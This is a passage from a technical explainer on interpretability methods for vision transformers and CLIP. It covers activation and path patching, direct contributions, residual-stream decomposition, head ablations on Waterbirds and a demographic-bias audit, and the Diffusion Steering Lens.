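If the researcher recomputes the scale, the score becomes $8/2.5 = 3.2$ and the direct contribution is 0.2. If she reuses the saved scale of 2, the score becomes 4 and the direct contribution is 1. The two figures differ because, at the recomputed scale, the head adds only $2/2.5 = 0.8$ and the contribution of the existing 6 shrinks from 3 to 2.4. A head that writes nothing along the classifier's directions can have a sizeable direct contribution through this shrinkage alone.

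Reusing the scale makes the calculation linear. If $w$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit difference, with $\gamma$ and the mean subtraction folded into it, the direct contribution is

$$\frac{w \cdot (s - s')}{\sigma}$$

and the contributions of several submodules add. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, a documentation page for a widely used language-model library, recommends the saved scale whenever a researcher examines one component of the stream by itself. Normalising the component afresh would divide it by its own spread, and a head that writes a tiny vector would then look as influential as one that writes a huge vector in the same direction. The library also offers the calculation for a single run, without a second input, under the name direct logit attribution. With a shared scale, the patched direct contribution is the difference between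 two such attributions.

Recomputing the scale instead gives the output the model would produce if the head's vector changed and every other submodule's vector stayed fixed. Wang and colleagues recompute it. Either choice is defensible, but the total effect in step 5 has to use the same one. Suppose the head in the example were instead the MLP of the last block. Its total effect is 0.2 when the final normalisation recomputes the scale as usual. Subtracting a direct contribution of 1, measured at the saved scale, leaves an "indirect contribution" of −0.8, even though there is no later submodule for it to pass through.

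The last MLP is therefore a useful test of the code. Its direct contribution should exactly equal its total effect, and if it doesn't, the two runs probably treat the normalisation differently. Using cosine similarity as the measure in CLIP adds a further complication, because cosine similarity divides by the length of the image embedding, which also depends on every submodule.

### Heads in the same layer

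All the heads in a block read the residual stream before any of them writes to it. Patching one head therefore cannot change the others in its block, so they don't need to be frozen. The MLP in the same block reads the stream after the heads have written to it, so it counts as a later submodule and is frozen. If the MLP is patched instead, freezing starts with the heads of the next block.

When several heads in a layer are patched together, their direct contributions add on a linear measure, but their total effects may not. Suppose the scalar model has a bypass of −3 and two heads in the same layer that each go from 0 to 2. Patching one head raises $z$ from −3 to −1. The MLP outputs 0 for any negative input, so the total effect is 2, all of it direct. Patching both heads raises $z$ to 1, and the MLP outputs 0.5. The joint total effect is therefore 4.5, although each head alone has a total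 effect of 2 and an indirect contribution of zero. Patching the heads one at a time would miss the MLP's response.

Attention layers also add a bias vector that belongs to no single head. It is the same in every run, so it cancels in any difference between runs. Researchers need to list it as a separate term only if they want the contributions to add up to the whole output.

When the model classifies from the class token, a head's output at the patch positions counts towards its total effect but not its direct contribution. If the researcher patches the head only at the class token in step 5, the measured indirect contribution leaves out the paths that start at the patch positions. Patching the head at every position includes these paths without changing the direct contribution.

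### Path patching

Freezing every later submodule is a special case of path patching, which changes the activations passed along chosen paths through a model and leaves the other paths unchanged. Wang and colleagues introduced the method to study how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their corrupted input was the same sentence with the names replaced by three unrelated ones.

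The algorithm takes one attention head as the sender and one or more receivers, which can be inputs to later heads or the final state of the residual stream. It makes four forward passes.

1. The first pass saves all activations on the corrupted sentence.
2. The second pass saves all activations on the original sentence.
3. The third pass runs the original sentence with the sender's corrupted output inserted and every other head frozen. It records what reaches the receiver.
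4. The fourth pass runs the original sentence with the recorded value inserted at the receiver, and everything after the receiver computes normally.

When the receiver is the final residual stream, the fourth pass only normalises the stream and computes the logits. Wang and colleagues ran this for every head at the last word of the sentence and averaged the results over more than 200 sentence pairs. Only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. Patching three of them sharply lowered the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. Patching two others raised it, so those two had been reducing it.

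These effects are direct in a looser sense than in step 4. In the third pass, Wang and colleagues froze the attention heads but recomputed the MLPs, so their measurement includes any route from a head through one or more MLPs to the output. They acknowledge this and define an indirect effect as one that passes through another head. In the scalar example, where the only later submodule is an MLP, their procedure would give the head a direct effect of 3 instead of 2.

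*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) uses the stricter version on the same model. It studies how GPT-2, given a sentence with the start year of a war, predicts a later end year. To measure the direct contribution of the layer 10 MLP, the experiment changes that MLP's output only where it enters the logits, while the attention heads and MLP of layer 11 still receive the old output. Both papers describe their result as a direct effect on the logits, so comparing such figures across papers requires checking whether later MLPs were recomputed after the patch or held fixed.

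Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes through any network. Their running example is a network with two layer functions, $f_0$ and $f_1$, where each layer adds its output to its input:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times in this formula, once for each route from input to output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each appearance its own copy:

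$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

If all four copies are the same, the network behaves as before. Setting one copy to the other image changes only what travels along one route. The scalar example fits this formula if $f_0$ is the head, $f_1$ is the MLP and $x$ carries the bypass value of 1 for either image. Switching only $x_1$ to the clean image raises the output by 2, to 3.5, and this increase is the direct contribution. Switching only $x_3$ raises it by 1, to 2.5, which is the indirect contribution. Switching both gives 4.5.

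The number of routes from a submodule to the output grows exponentially with the number of later blocks. In a vision transformer with 12 blocks of 12 heads, a route can pass through any one of the 12 heads in a block or skip them all, and then pass through the MLP or skip it, which gives $13 \times 2 = 26$ options per block. A head in the first block therefore has $2 \times 26^{11}$ routes to the output, or about 7 quadrillion, even without counting the different token positions. Only one of these routes avoids every later submodule. Freezing the later submodules removes the effect of all the other routes at once, so there is no need to list them.

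None of these three studies tested a vision transformer. The algorithm also applies to vision transformers because it depends only on the residual sum, which they have too, but the findings about particular heads do not.

### Requirements and cost

Activation patching requires reading and overwriting activations inside the model, which rules out models available only through a commercial interface. It also requires two runs whose activations correspond token by token. This is easier with images than with text, because two images of the same size always give the same number of tokens, while two sentences with the same number of words may not. If the corrupted image is an edited copy of the clean one, the unedited image patches also show the same thing in both. The researcher must turn off random components such as dropout, which disables units at random during training, or the runs will differ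 for reasons unrelated to the patching.

For a model the size of ViT-Base, with 144 heads and 12 MLPs, the cost for one pair of images is as follows.

| Measurement | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Saving activations on both images | 2 |
| Direct contributions of all submodules, by addition | 0 more |
| Total effects of all submodules | 156 more |
| Direct effects of heads with MLPs recomputed | 144 more |

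Once the two runs are in memory, computing the direct contributions thus takes almost no further compute, and 158 passes are enough for all three quantities. Running step 3 literally for every submodule, instead of adding vectors, takes 314. Averaging over 200 image pairs multiplies these counts by 200, so the shortcut takes 31,600 passes. The passes for total effects can also start at the patched layer, since nothing before it changes.

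Path patching takes a lot of computation when researchers trace a whole circuit, because every head they find becomes a new receiver and they test all earlier heads against it. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) first discarded heads that a less computationally demanding pruning method marked as irrelevant, which removed 56% of the candidates on average. Path patching on the remaining heads took between 59.63% and 93.27% less computation than on the full model. They tested four language models and no vision transformers, so the savings could differ for images.

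### What "without training" means

Takatsuki and colleagues call their lens training-free, meaning that the researcher fits no new parameters to explain the already trained vision transformer. A linear probe, by contrast, has to learn its weights from labelled activations, one set for each property the researcher thinks to test. Takatsuki and colleagues point out that it is unclear which properties, or how many, to choose for visual representations. Freezing needs no list of properties, though the output measure still limits what the method can detect.

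Some methods intervene in the model and train as well. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, split a vision transformer of the ViT-Base size into 82,944 components, each a single row of a weight matrix. For each image they set a random 5% of the components to zero, about 4,100 at a time, and recorded the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival. After 200,000 such ablations per image, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the margin from the components still in place:

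$$f(C') \approx b + \sum_{i \notin C'} w_i$$

Here $C'$ is the set of ablated components, $b$ is a constant and $w_i$ is the score of component $i$.

The scores predicted the effects of new random ablations better than four alternatives did, at every ablation rate that Shah and colleagues tried. One alternative, which they liken to activation patching, removed components one at a time by zeroing their weights instead of replacing their activations. Its worse predictions are unsurprising, because a component's effect in an intact model can differ from its effect when thousands of others are missing, and the regression was fit only to examples with thousands missing.

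For the same reason, the scores cannot replace the measurement in step 4. Each $w_i$ estimates a component's average effect across many damaged versions of the model, and it combines the component's direct contribution to the output with later components' responses to it. Freezing later components gives an exact difference for one pair of images, but it cannot predict the effect of removing many components at once. The two methods differ in computation partly because of the number of components measured, since removing 82,944 components one at a time would itself take 82,944 passes.

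Whether an interpretability method requires training is separate from whether it alters the network. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, sort methods into those that observe a network and those that alter it. Probing only observes the network but requires training, while the regression of Shah and colleagues requires both training and altering the network. Activation patching alters the network without any training. Direct logit attribution does neither, because it only takes dot products of activations from an ordinary run.

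### Hooks in Prisma

Software for these experiments relies on hooks, which are functions that run at named points in the model's computation. Each hook receives the activation at its point and can save or replace it. The open-source toolkit Prisma provides hooks for vision transformers. Joseph describes it in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* as an adaptation of TransformerLens. Prisma's main class, HookedViT, wraps ordinary image classifiers, small CLIP models and a video transformer.

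TransformerLens names each point by its block and quantity. For example, `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` is the residual stream after block 5, counting from zero. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes `run_with_cache`, which runs the model and returns its output and a dictionary of every saved activation. This single command covers steps 1 and 2 of the algorithm. For the later steps, the researcher attaches hooks that return saved values. The library can remove these hooks automatically after a run, which guards against the common mistake of leaving one attached and patching every later run.

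One hook on the output of an attention layer freezes all 12 heads, because that output is the sum of the heads plus the bias. For a head in the fifth of 12 blocks, the researcher attaches 16 hooks: one to insert the patch, one to freeze that block's MLP, and two to freeze each of the seven later blocks. Freezing the final normalisation takes one more hook, on the saved scale.

The library stores two easily confused versions of a head's output. The first, `z`, is the head's weighted average of values before its slice of the output matrix is applied. The second, `result`, is the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. Inserting a clean `z` has the same effect as inserting a clean `result`, because `z` determines `result`. However, the addition formula for direct contributions requires `result`. In ViT-Base, `result` takes 12 times as much memory, because it has 768 numbers per token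 for each head, while `z` has 64.

Joseph used Prisma to patch a vision transformer on an image that the model classified as a tabby cat. Replacing `z` at the class token in head 4 of layer 11 switched the prediction to Border collie. Later submodules were not frozen, so this is a total effect. Prisma counts layers from zero, so in a 12-block model layer 11 is the last, and only its MLP comes after the head. Freezing that MLP would show how much of the switch the head produces directly. Joseph demonstrated this on one image and lists as an open problem whether the head plays the same role in other images that contain both cats and dogs.

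## Reading direct contributions from CLIP's residual sum

One ordinary forward pass through CLIP is enough to compute every submodule's direct contribution to the image embedding. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt write the embedding as a sum of vectors, one for each part of the model. They replace some of these vectors with averages and measure how much worse CLIP classifies images.

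### Splitting the embedding

Leaving out the final normalisation for now, CLIP's image embedding is the class token's final vector multiplied by a projection matrix $P$. The final vector is a sum, and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding the products. The embedding $E$ is therefore

$$E = P z_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} P\,\mathrm{MSA}_\ell + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} P\,m_\ell$$

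where $z_0$ is the initial class token, and $\mathrm{MSA}_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the vectors that the attention layer and the MLP of block $\ell$ add to the class token.

Each attention layer's term splits further, because a head's output is a weighted average over positions. Apart from bias vectors, which are the same for every image,

$$\mathrm{MSA}_\ell = \sum_{h} \sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{\ell,h}\, W^{\ell,h}\, \mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1,i})$$

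Here $\alpha_i^{\ell,h}$ is the attention weight that the class token gives to position $i$ in head $h$, and $W^{\ell,h}$ combines the head's value matrix with its slice of the output matrix. Position 0 is the class token. In ViT-L-14, a CLIP encoder with 24 layers of 16 heads and 257 positions, the attention part of one embedding is a sum of 98,688 vectors. Summing over positions gives one vector per head, and summing over layers and heads gives one per position.

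All these vectors lie in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings. The dot product of a head's vector with the embedding of "A photo of a dog." is therefore the amount the head directly adds to the image's score for that sentence, before CLIP divides by the length of the image embedding.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) point out in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* that a position in this split is a token entering a particular layer, not a patch of the original image. By the late layers, attention has mixed information between tokens, but the tokens still seem to keep much of their spatial meaning. When Gandelsman and colleagues used the per-position scores to separate objects from backgrounds in 4,276 images, they labelled 75.21% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.27% for the best of six earlier heatmap methods.

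The decomposition also requires that no nonlinear function be applied to the residual stream between additions. CLIP's ResNet encoders, which are convolutional networks, apply a ReLU after each addition. A ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so the outputs of early layers do not remain separate terms in the sum. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, could therefore decompose only the last stage of those models.

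### Absorbing the final normalisation

Many CLIP implementations normalise the class token just before the projection. Gandelsman and colleagues save the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from the forward pass and rewrite the normalisation as

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma} \odot x - \Big(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\,\gamma - \beta\Big)$$

They hold $\sigma$ at its saved value and fold the factor $\gamma/\sigma$ into $P$. They divide the vector in brackets equally among the attention terms, so the terms add up exactly to the embedding.

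*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the same decomposition and describes the bracketed vector as independent of the image. This is not quite right, because $\mu$ and $\sigma$ differ between images. The error does not affect the total, but giving each head an equal share of this vector credits it with a small part of the other submodules' outputs. Subtracting each term's own mean would avoid this, since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means.

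With $\sigma$ fixed, replacing a head's output $s$ with $s'$ in the sum changes the embedding by $P(\gamma \odot (s' - s))/\sigma$. Patching the head while freezing every later submodule and keeping the saved scale produces exactly the same change.

The two vectors must be divided by the same $\sigma$. Suppose a head adds 2 to a score on each of two images, but $\sigma$ is 2 for one image and 2.5 for the other. Dividing each term by its own $\sigma$ gives 1 and 0.8, a difference of 0.2 even though the head's output did not change.

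The choice between saving and recomputing the scale $\sigma$ matters less for zero-shot classification than for a logit difference. A new $\sigma$ multiplies every part of the embedding except $P\beta$ by the same factor, so it can change the class ranking only by changing the weight of $P\beta$ relative to the rest. The length of the image embedding does not affect the ranking, because it divides every class's score equally.

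### Averaging out direct contributions

Gandelsman and colleagues used mean ablation to test which terms matter. They replaced a term in the sum with its average over ImageNet's validation images, left the other terms unchanged, and measured zero-shot accuracy on the same images. Peng and colleagues repeated the test with averages over batches of images and added the opposite case, replacing all the attention terms with their averages and keeping the MLP terms. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

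| Model | Gandelsman and colleagues: intact | MLPs averaged | Peng and colleagues: intact | MLPs averaged | Attention averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | – | – | 65.63 | 64.52 | 0.18 |
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 68.58 | 67.73 | 0.13 |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.01 | 73.22 | 0.05 |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.40 | 75.36 | 0.03 |

Replacing every MLP's direct contribution with its average lowers accuracy by about 1 to 3 percentage points. Doing the same to the attention terms lowers it to about chance, which is 0.1% with 1,000 classes. The last four attention layers account for most of the attention layers' direct effect. Gandelsman and colleagues averaged out the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first, and accuracy hardly changed until they reached those four.

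Peng and colleagues also report a drop of 0.3 to 0.7 points from averaging out the initial class token. This is puzzling because that token is the same for every image, so averaging it should change almost nothing. They may instead have ablated what the class token contributes by attending to itself. Gandelsman and colleagues tested that term and found similarly small drops of about 1 point.

MLPs and early layers may still be important despite these results, because the ablation changes a term in the final sum only after the model has finished computing. All the other terms still reflect the submodule's original output. Suppose an MLP in block 10 adds 2 to the residual stream in a direction that $P$ discards, and a head in block 22 reads this and adds 3 to the score for "cat". Averaging out the MLP's term leaves the score unchanged, but removing the MLP during the forward pass would lower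 it by 3.

In ViT-L-14, the last four attention layers read a residual stream that 20 earlier blocks have written to. The direct contributions of these heads can therefore depend heavily on MLPs and early heads. Gandelsman and colleagues say they measured only direct effects and leave indirect effects to future work. Some of that work has since traced the second-order effects of CLIP's neurons through later attention heads.

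Not all vision transformers show this concentration in the last few layers either. Balasubramanian and colleagues automated the decomposition by tracing a model's computation back from its output until reaching a nonlinear step. They applied it to six models and averaged out layers one after another, starting from the last. In CLIP and in DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, accuracy fell quickly to zero. In four models trained on ImageNet itself, it fell gradually and reached zero only after they had averaged out more than half the layers. In MaxViT, one of these four, averaging out the last four layers had little effect. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet-trained models encode useful features redundantly across layers.

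### Labelling heads with text

Gandelsman and colleagues looked for sentences that describe how a head's output varies from image to image. Their algorithm, TextSpan, starts from a pool of 3,498 descriptions they generated with ChatGPT and proceeds as follows.

1. Collect the head's direct contributions on many images, and embed every description with CLIP's text encoder. Keep only the part of each text embedding that lies in the space spanned by the head's contributions.
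2. For each description, take the dot product with the head's contribution on every image, and compute the variance of the results.
3. Select the description with the highest variance.
4. Remove its direction from the head's contributions and from the remaining descriptions, so that the next choice has to explain something new.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list is long enough.

Gandelsman and colleagues labelled one head in the second-to-last layer of ViT-L-14 a shape head because its top descriptions were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". The descriptions for other heads were mostly about colours, places, textures or numbers of objects.

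To test whether the descriptions capture what the heads contribute, they projected the output of each of the 64 heads in the last four layers onto that head's 60 descriptions and replaced the rest of the embedding with its average. ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. The generated sentences gave higher accuracy than the same number of common English words or random vectors.

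That test supports the set of 60 descriptions as a whole, not the single word a person picks to summarize them. Many lists have no obvious theme. One head in the last layer has the letters N and J among its top five descriptions, along with "Serendipitous discovery" and "A fin". Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some heads may have no coherent role, lack suitable descriptions in the pool, or make sense only in combination with other heads. Balasubramanian and colleagues also found no one-to-one match between components and features in other vision transformers, and they score every pairing of component and feature instead of labeling each component.

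### Removing background heads on Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. A model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but the background can mislead it, as when a landbird appears in front of water. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan descriptions, marked the heads that seemed to encode geographical or scene locations, and replaced those heads' direct contributions with their averages. As a control, they did the same for ten random heads, repeated this five times, and kept the best result.

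| Model | Intact | Location heads averaged | Best random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

In ViT-L-14, accuracy on the worst group, landbirds on water, rose from 48% to 73%. Accuracy on waterbirds on land also rose, from 66.2% to 77.8%, while accuracy on the two groups with matching backgrounds changed by at most 1 point. We would expect this pattern if the heads had been adding background information to the score.

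The other results are less clear. Ablating the best random set of heads raised worst-group accuracy in ViT-L-14 by 10 points, so a gain from ablating the chosen heads does not by itself prove that they encode location. In ViT-H-14, accuracy on waterbirds in front of water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%, which suggests that the ablated heads also carried information the model needed.

Peng and colleagues reran the head ablation on ViT-L-14 and again found large gains on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy rose from 52.5% to 75.3%. They also tested it on ViT-B-16 with UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead the model. Accuracy on images with an unusual background rose from 37.2% to 50.8%, but accuracy on images with the usual combinations fell from 82.0% to 58.0%, and average accuracy fell from 63.1% to 53.9%. Averaging out a head removes everything it contributes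 directly, including any information that helps identify the car.

Peng and colleagues' own method keeps all the heads and splits the sum by position. It estimates how likely each position is to show background and builds a background embedding from the positions' direct contributions. It then subtracts part of the background's score from the image's score. It also combines the object's embedding with embeddings of other scenes and includes the resulting scores in the prediction. Depending on the source of the other scenes, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ViT-L-14 rose to between 80.8% and 85.7%. On UrbanCars, average accuracy rose to between 68.3% and 71.9%. They report their best run, so a typical run may do less well.

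Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debiasing CLIP* that choosing heads by reading lists of descriptions is also slow and often inconclusive. They instead use images whose background conflicts with the bird, and record which head contributes most to the correct class over its rival in each image. They then compare the images CLIP classifies correctly with those it gets wrong. They interpret a head that stands out among the errors as encoding the background, and one that stands out among the correct answers as encoding the bird. This method needs labels for both the bird and the background, or CLIP's own guesses at them. They replace the background heads' outputs with their averages, and found that setting them to zero worked equally well.

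### Auditing CLIP for demographic bias

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) applied the decomposition to all 384 heads of ViT-L-14. They used 25,416 photographs of people in 42 professions from FACET, a computer vision fairness benchmark. The intact model classified 64.30% of the photographs correctly, but it labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors.

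For each head and profession, they averaged the head's direct contributions over all the photographs and compared the average with text embeddings for the profession and for demographic groups. A head became a candidate if it aligned clearly more with one demographic group than with the others and also aligned somewhat with the profession. They also added professions and demographic groups to TextSpan's pool of descriptions, since the algorithm can only choose from that pool.

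The procedure picked out four heads for gender, all in the last three layers. Yasser and colleagues measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the model's predictions are unrelated to gender and 1 when the association is as strong as possible. Averaging out the four heads lowered V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy to 64.72%. Doing the same to ten random sets of four heads from the same layers gave a mean V of 0.381, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

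This comparison somewhat favours the selected heads, because Yasser and colleagues chose them by trying 2,400 combinations of thresholds on the same photographs they used for the final measurement. They kept the combination that reduced V most without lowering accuracy, and did not search for the best random set in the same way. Still, the reduction is more than nine times the standard deviation of the random sets, which is probably too large for the search alone to explain.

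Most of the change for doctors came from one head in the last layer. Averaging out this head alone raised the share of female doctors the model classified correctly from 13.4% to 26.3%, and averaging out all four heads raised it to 29.6%. But accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 points, because the model labelled more nurses as doctors. Yasser and colleagues therefore treat ablation as a diagnostic test and advise against using it to remove bias. The same procedure worked poorly for age. Averaging out three candidate heads only lowered V for age from 0.224 to 0.222, and raised it for security guards, the profession with the strongest age bias.

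The ablation supports the conclusion that this head writes gender information directly into the embedding, but not Yasser and colleagues' broader interpretation of the gender result as a narrow bottleneck just before the output. Earlier heads may detect gender and pass the information on, which the ablation cannot measure. Yasser and colleagues analyzed only the last four layers because, they argued, earlier layers barely vary between images. A small direct effect does not establish this, because an early head's output could vary a great deal in directions that only later submodules use.

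### Ablating whole heads

In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead changed heads during the forward pass. They multiplied a chosen head's attention weights on all image patches by 0.1 and rescaled the weights to sum to one, so that the head drew mostly on the class token. Later submodules recomputed their outputs and could compensate for the change, so the result is a total effect.

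They first ablated each of the 144 heads of a Chinese-language CLIP model in turn and measured how well it retrieved images from captions. They scored it by mean recall, which is the percentage of captions whose correct image ranked in the top 1, 5 or 10, averaged over those three cutoffs. The intact model scored 79.9. Ablating one head in the last layer raised the score to 81.1, while ablating another in the same layer lowered it to 76.2.

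Ablating one head in the fourth of the 12 layers lowered the score to 77.2. This CLIP model differs from the ones Gandelsman and colleagues tested, but if its early layers also have little direct effect, most of the loss must have come through later submodules. Averaging out only the head's term in the final sum would then not have shown that part of the loss.

The best of 144 results on only 1,000 images could be partly luck. Lin and colleagues therefore ablated all the heads that had helped when removed individually and tested the model on separate images, where mean recall rose from 81.1 to 82.6. They then used a genetic algorithm, guided by 1,000 image-caption pairs, to search for the best combination of heads to ablate in English-language CLIP models. This led them to ablate between 31% and 40% of the heads, more in the early and late layers than in the middle. For the smallest model,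 mean recall on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, rose from 58.9 to 61.5.

Like the Waterbirds experiment, these experiments show that a head can make CLIP's output worse, but not how. The head's vector may push the embedding in an unhelpful direction, or it may make the outputs of later submodules worse. Only one MLP follows a head in the last layer, so such a head has few ways to contribute indirectly, whereas an early head's effect could be entirely indirect.

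Whether a head is harmful also depends on the task. The combination the genetic algorithm found raised the share of correct first results on everyday photographs from 74.8% to 77.4%. On images of computer code, calculations and Chinese text, it lowered the share from 17.1% to 14.6%.

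## Showing a direct contribution as an image: the Diffusion Steering Lens

The sentences that describe CLIP's heads can only come from a pool that someone compiled beforehand. Takatsuki and colleagues' Diffusion Steering Lens uses an image generator to turn one submodule's direct contribution into a picture instead of words. The method combines freezing later submodules with two older techniques, Logit Lens and Diffusion Lens, which both decode a model's intermediate state as if it were the final one.

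### Logit Lens

A transformer computes its answer from the final residual stream in two steps, a normalisation and a multiplication by an output matrix. Logit Lens applies the same two steps to the stream at an earlier point:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W\,\mathrm{LN}_f(z_\ell)$$

Here $z_\ell$ is the stream after block $\ell$, $\mathrm{LN}_f$ is the model's final normalisation and $W$ is its output matrix. The technique dates from 2020, when it showed that a fair prediction of the next word can often be read from GPT-2's stream well before the last layer. It needs no training, and it can work because each block only adds to the stream, so successive layers tend to represent the same thing in the same directions.

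*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that Logit Lens fails to get plausible predictions from the language models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seems to work, different layers may represent the same feature differently, so an unreadable intermediate stream can still hold information that later layers would translate. Direct contributions avoid this problem because, by definition, they reach the output matrix without any translation. Applying Logit Lens to one submodule's output instead of the whole stream is called direct logit attribution.

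Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) applied the idea to image classifiers in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*. They multiplied every token in every block by the classifier's output matrix and checked where the correct class ranked. In a 12-block model with 32-pixel patches, the correct class ranked first at 60.73% of the patch positions in the last block, although the classifier reads only the class token. When they stopped the patches from attending to one another, the figure fell to 0.12%. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the classifier to the class token after each layer to find where the correct class first becomes the top prediction.

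Both studies express their results as class names. Vilas and colleagues note that image classifiers choose from a more restricted set of outputs than language models do. A head that responds to lighting or camera angle can only show up as the classes that tend to occur with that lighting or angle. Takatsuki and colleagues used images instead for this reason.

### Diffusion Lens

A text-to-image generator has two main parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by those vectors. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, guided the diffusion model with vectors from an earlier layer of the text encoder:

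$$I_\ell = \mathrm{Diff}\big(\mathrm{LN}_f(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the encoder's state after block $\ell$, and $\mathrm{Diff}$ is the whole diffusion process. The images were meaningless without the final normalisation.

They tried this on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Deep Floyd. In Deep Floyd's 24-block text encoder, correct pictures appeared between layers 4 and 16 for a single object, between layers 16 and 20 for an object with a colour, and only around layers 20 to 24 for two coloured objects. The intermediate pictures also helped to explain mistakes. For "A green cat and a blue rocket", the generator drew each object correctly from some intermediate layer but failed to combine them at the end. For "A black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer. Someone has to look at such pictures to learn from them. Human annotators and GPT-4V together answered about 66,560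 questions about them.

Toker and colleagues decoded the output of whole blocks and suggested single heads and MLPs as a next step.

### From text encoders to image encoders

Using Diffusion Lens on a vision transformer requires a generator that takes an image embedding as input. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) introduced one, known as unCLIP, whose diffusion decoder inverts CLIP's image embeddings. Encoding a photograph with CLIP and decoding the result produces a variation on the photograph, and the variation gives some idea of which details the embedding kept. *un$^2$CLIP* (2025) uses this process to illustrate why CLIP gets certain visual questions wrong.

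Takatsuki and colleagues used Kandinsky 2.2, which builds on unCLIP, according to Hugging Face's *Kandinsky 2.2*. Its image encoder is CLIP ViT-bigG/14, a vision transformer with 48 blocks of 16 heads. They first decoded the residual stream at successive layers for eight photographs from ImageNet's validation set. In their example, a photograph of a cup, the decoded image starts to resemble the input around layer 30.

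They contrast this with text encoders, where they say Diffusion Lens gives meaningful images from layer 0. They attribute the difference to the type of data. The class token probably contributes too, since an image decoded from it cannot resemble the input until attention has moved enough information there from the patches.

The lens gave much worse results for single heads, whose output it has to normalise and decode as if it were a complete residual stream. Takatsuki and colleagues ranked all the heads by the cosine similarity between their pictures and the input in CLIP's embedding space. Even among the top six, most pictures did not match the one from the residual stream. A head in the last block produced something like a snake, which they count as a meaningful contribution, but many heads and MLPs produced pictures that resembled one another and not the input.

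They don't explain why the pictures look so alike. One likely reason is that much of a head's output is the same for every image. Suppose the output is the sum of a constant part of length 10 and an image-dependent part of length 2, at right angles to each other. The cosine between the whole output and the image-dependent part is $2/\sqrt{104}$, or about 0.20. The normalisation rescales both parts equally, so the constant part dominates the picture.

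The residual stream also has constant parts, but they do little harm there because the decoder was trained on embeddings of complete images, which include the constant parts of every submodule. It was never trained on one head's constant part alone.

### The steering procedure

The Diffusion Steering Lens replaces the single head's output with an exaggerated difference between two runs.

1. Run the encoder on the photograph and save the chosen submodule's output, $x$.
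2. Run the encoder on an image of random Gaussian noise. Save the same submodule's output, $x^*$, and the outputs of all later submodules.
3. Run the noise image again, and replace the chosen submodule's output with
$$x_{\text{new}} = x^* + \alpha\,(x - x^*)$$
4. Hold every later head and MLP at its output from step 2.
5. Pass the result through the final normalisation and projection, and decode it with Kandinsky in 25 diffusion steps.

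With $\alpha = 1$, step 3 inserts the clean output, and the first four steps are ordinary denoising with later submodules frozen. Takatsuki and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 100, which puts the inserted vector a hundred times as far from the noise value as the clean output is. They report that the images are noisy at low values of $\alpha$ and stable above 10.

Daujotas had already combined steering with a diffusion decoder in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*. It extracts features from CLIP's image embeddings, such as golden retrievers, image borders, or two of something. Editing a feature and decoding the result previews the feature's effect. Finding these features requires training a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The Diffusion Steering Lens needs no training, but its units are coarser because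 one head may write several such features, and the picture will mix them.

With the Diffusion Steering Lens, the six heads whose images are most similar to the input include some from earlier layers. For example, head 4 of layer 36, which Diffusion Lens had missed, gave an image close to the one from the residual stream. But the model has 768 heads, so the top six are weak evidence of what a typical head's image looks like under either method.

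### What a large α does

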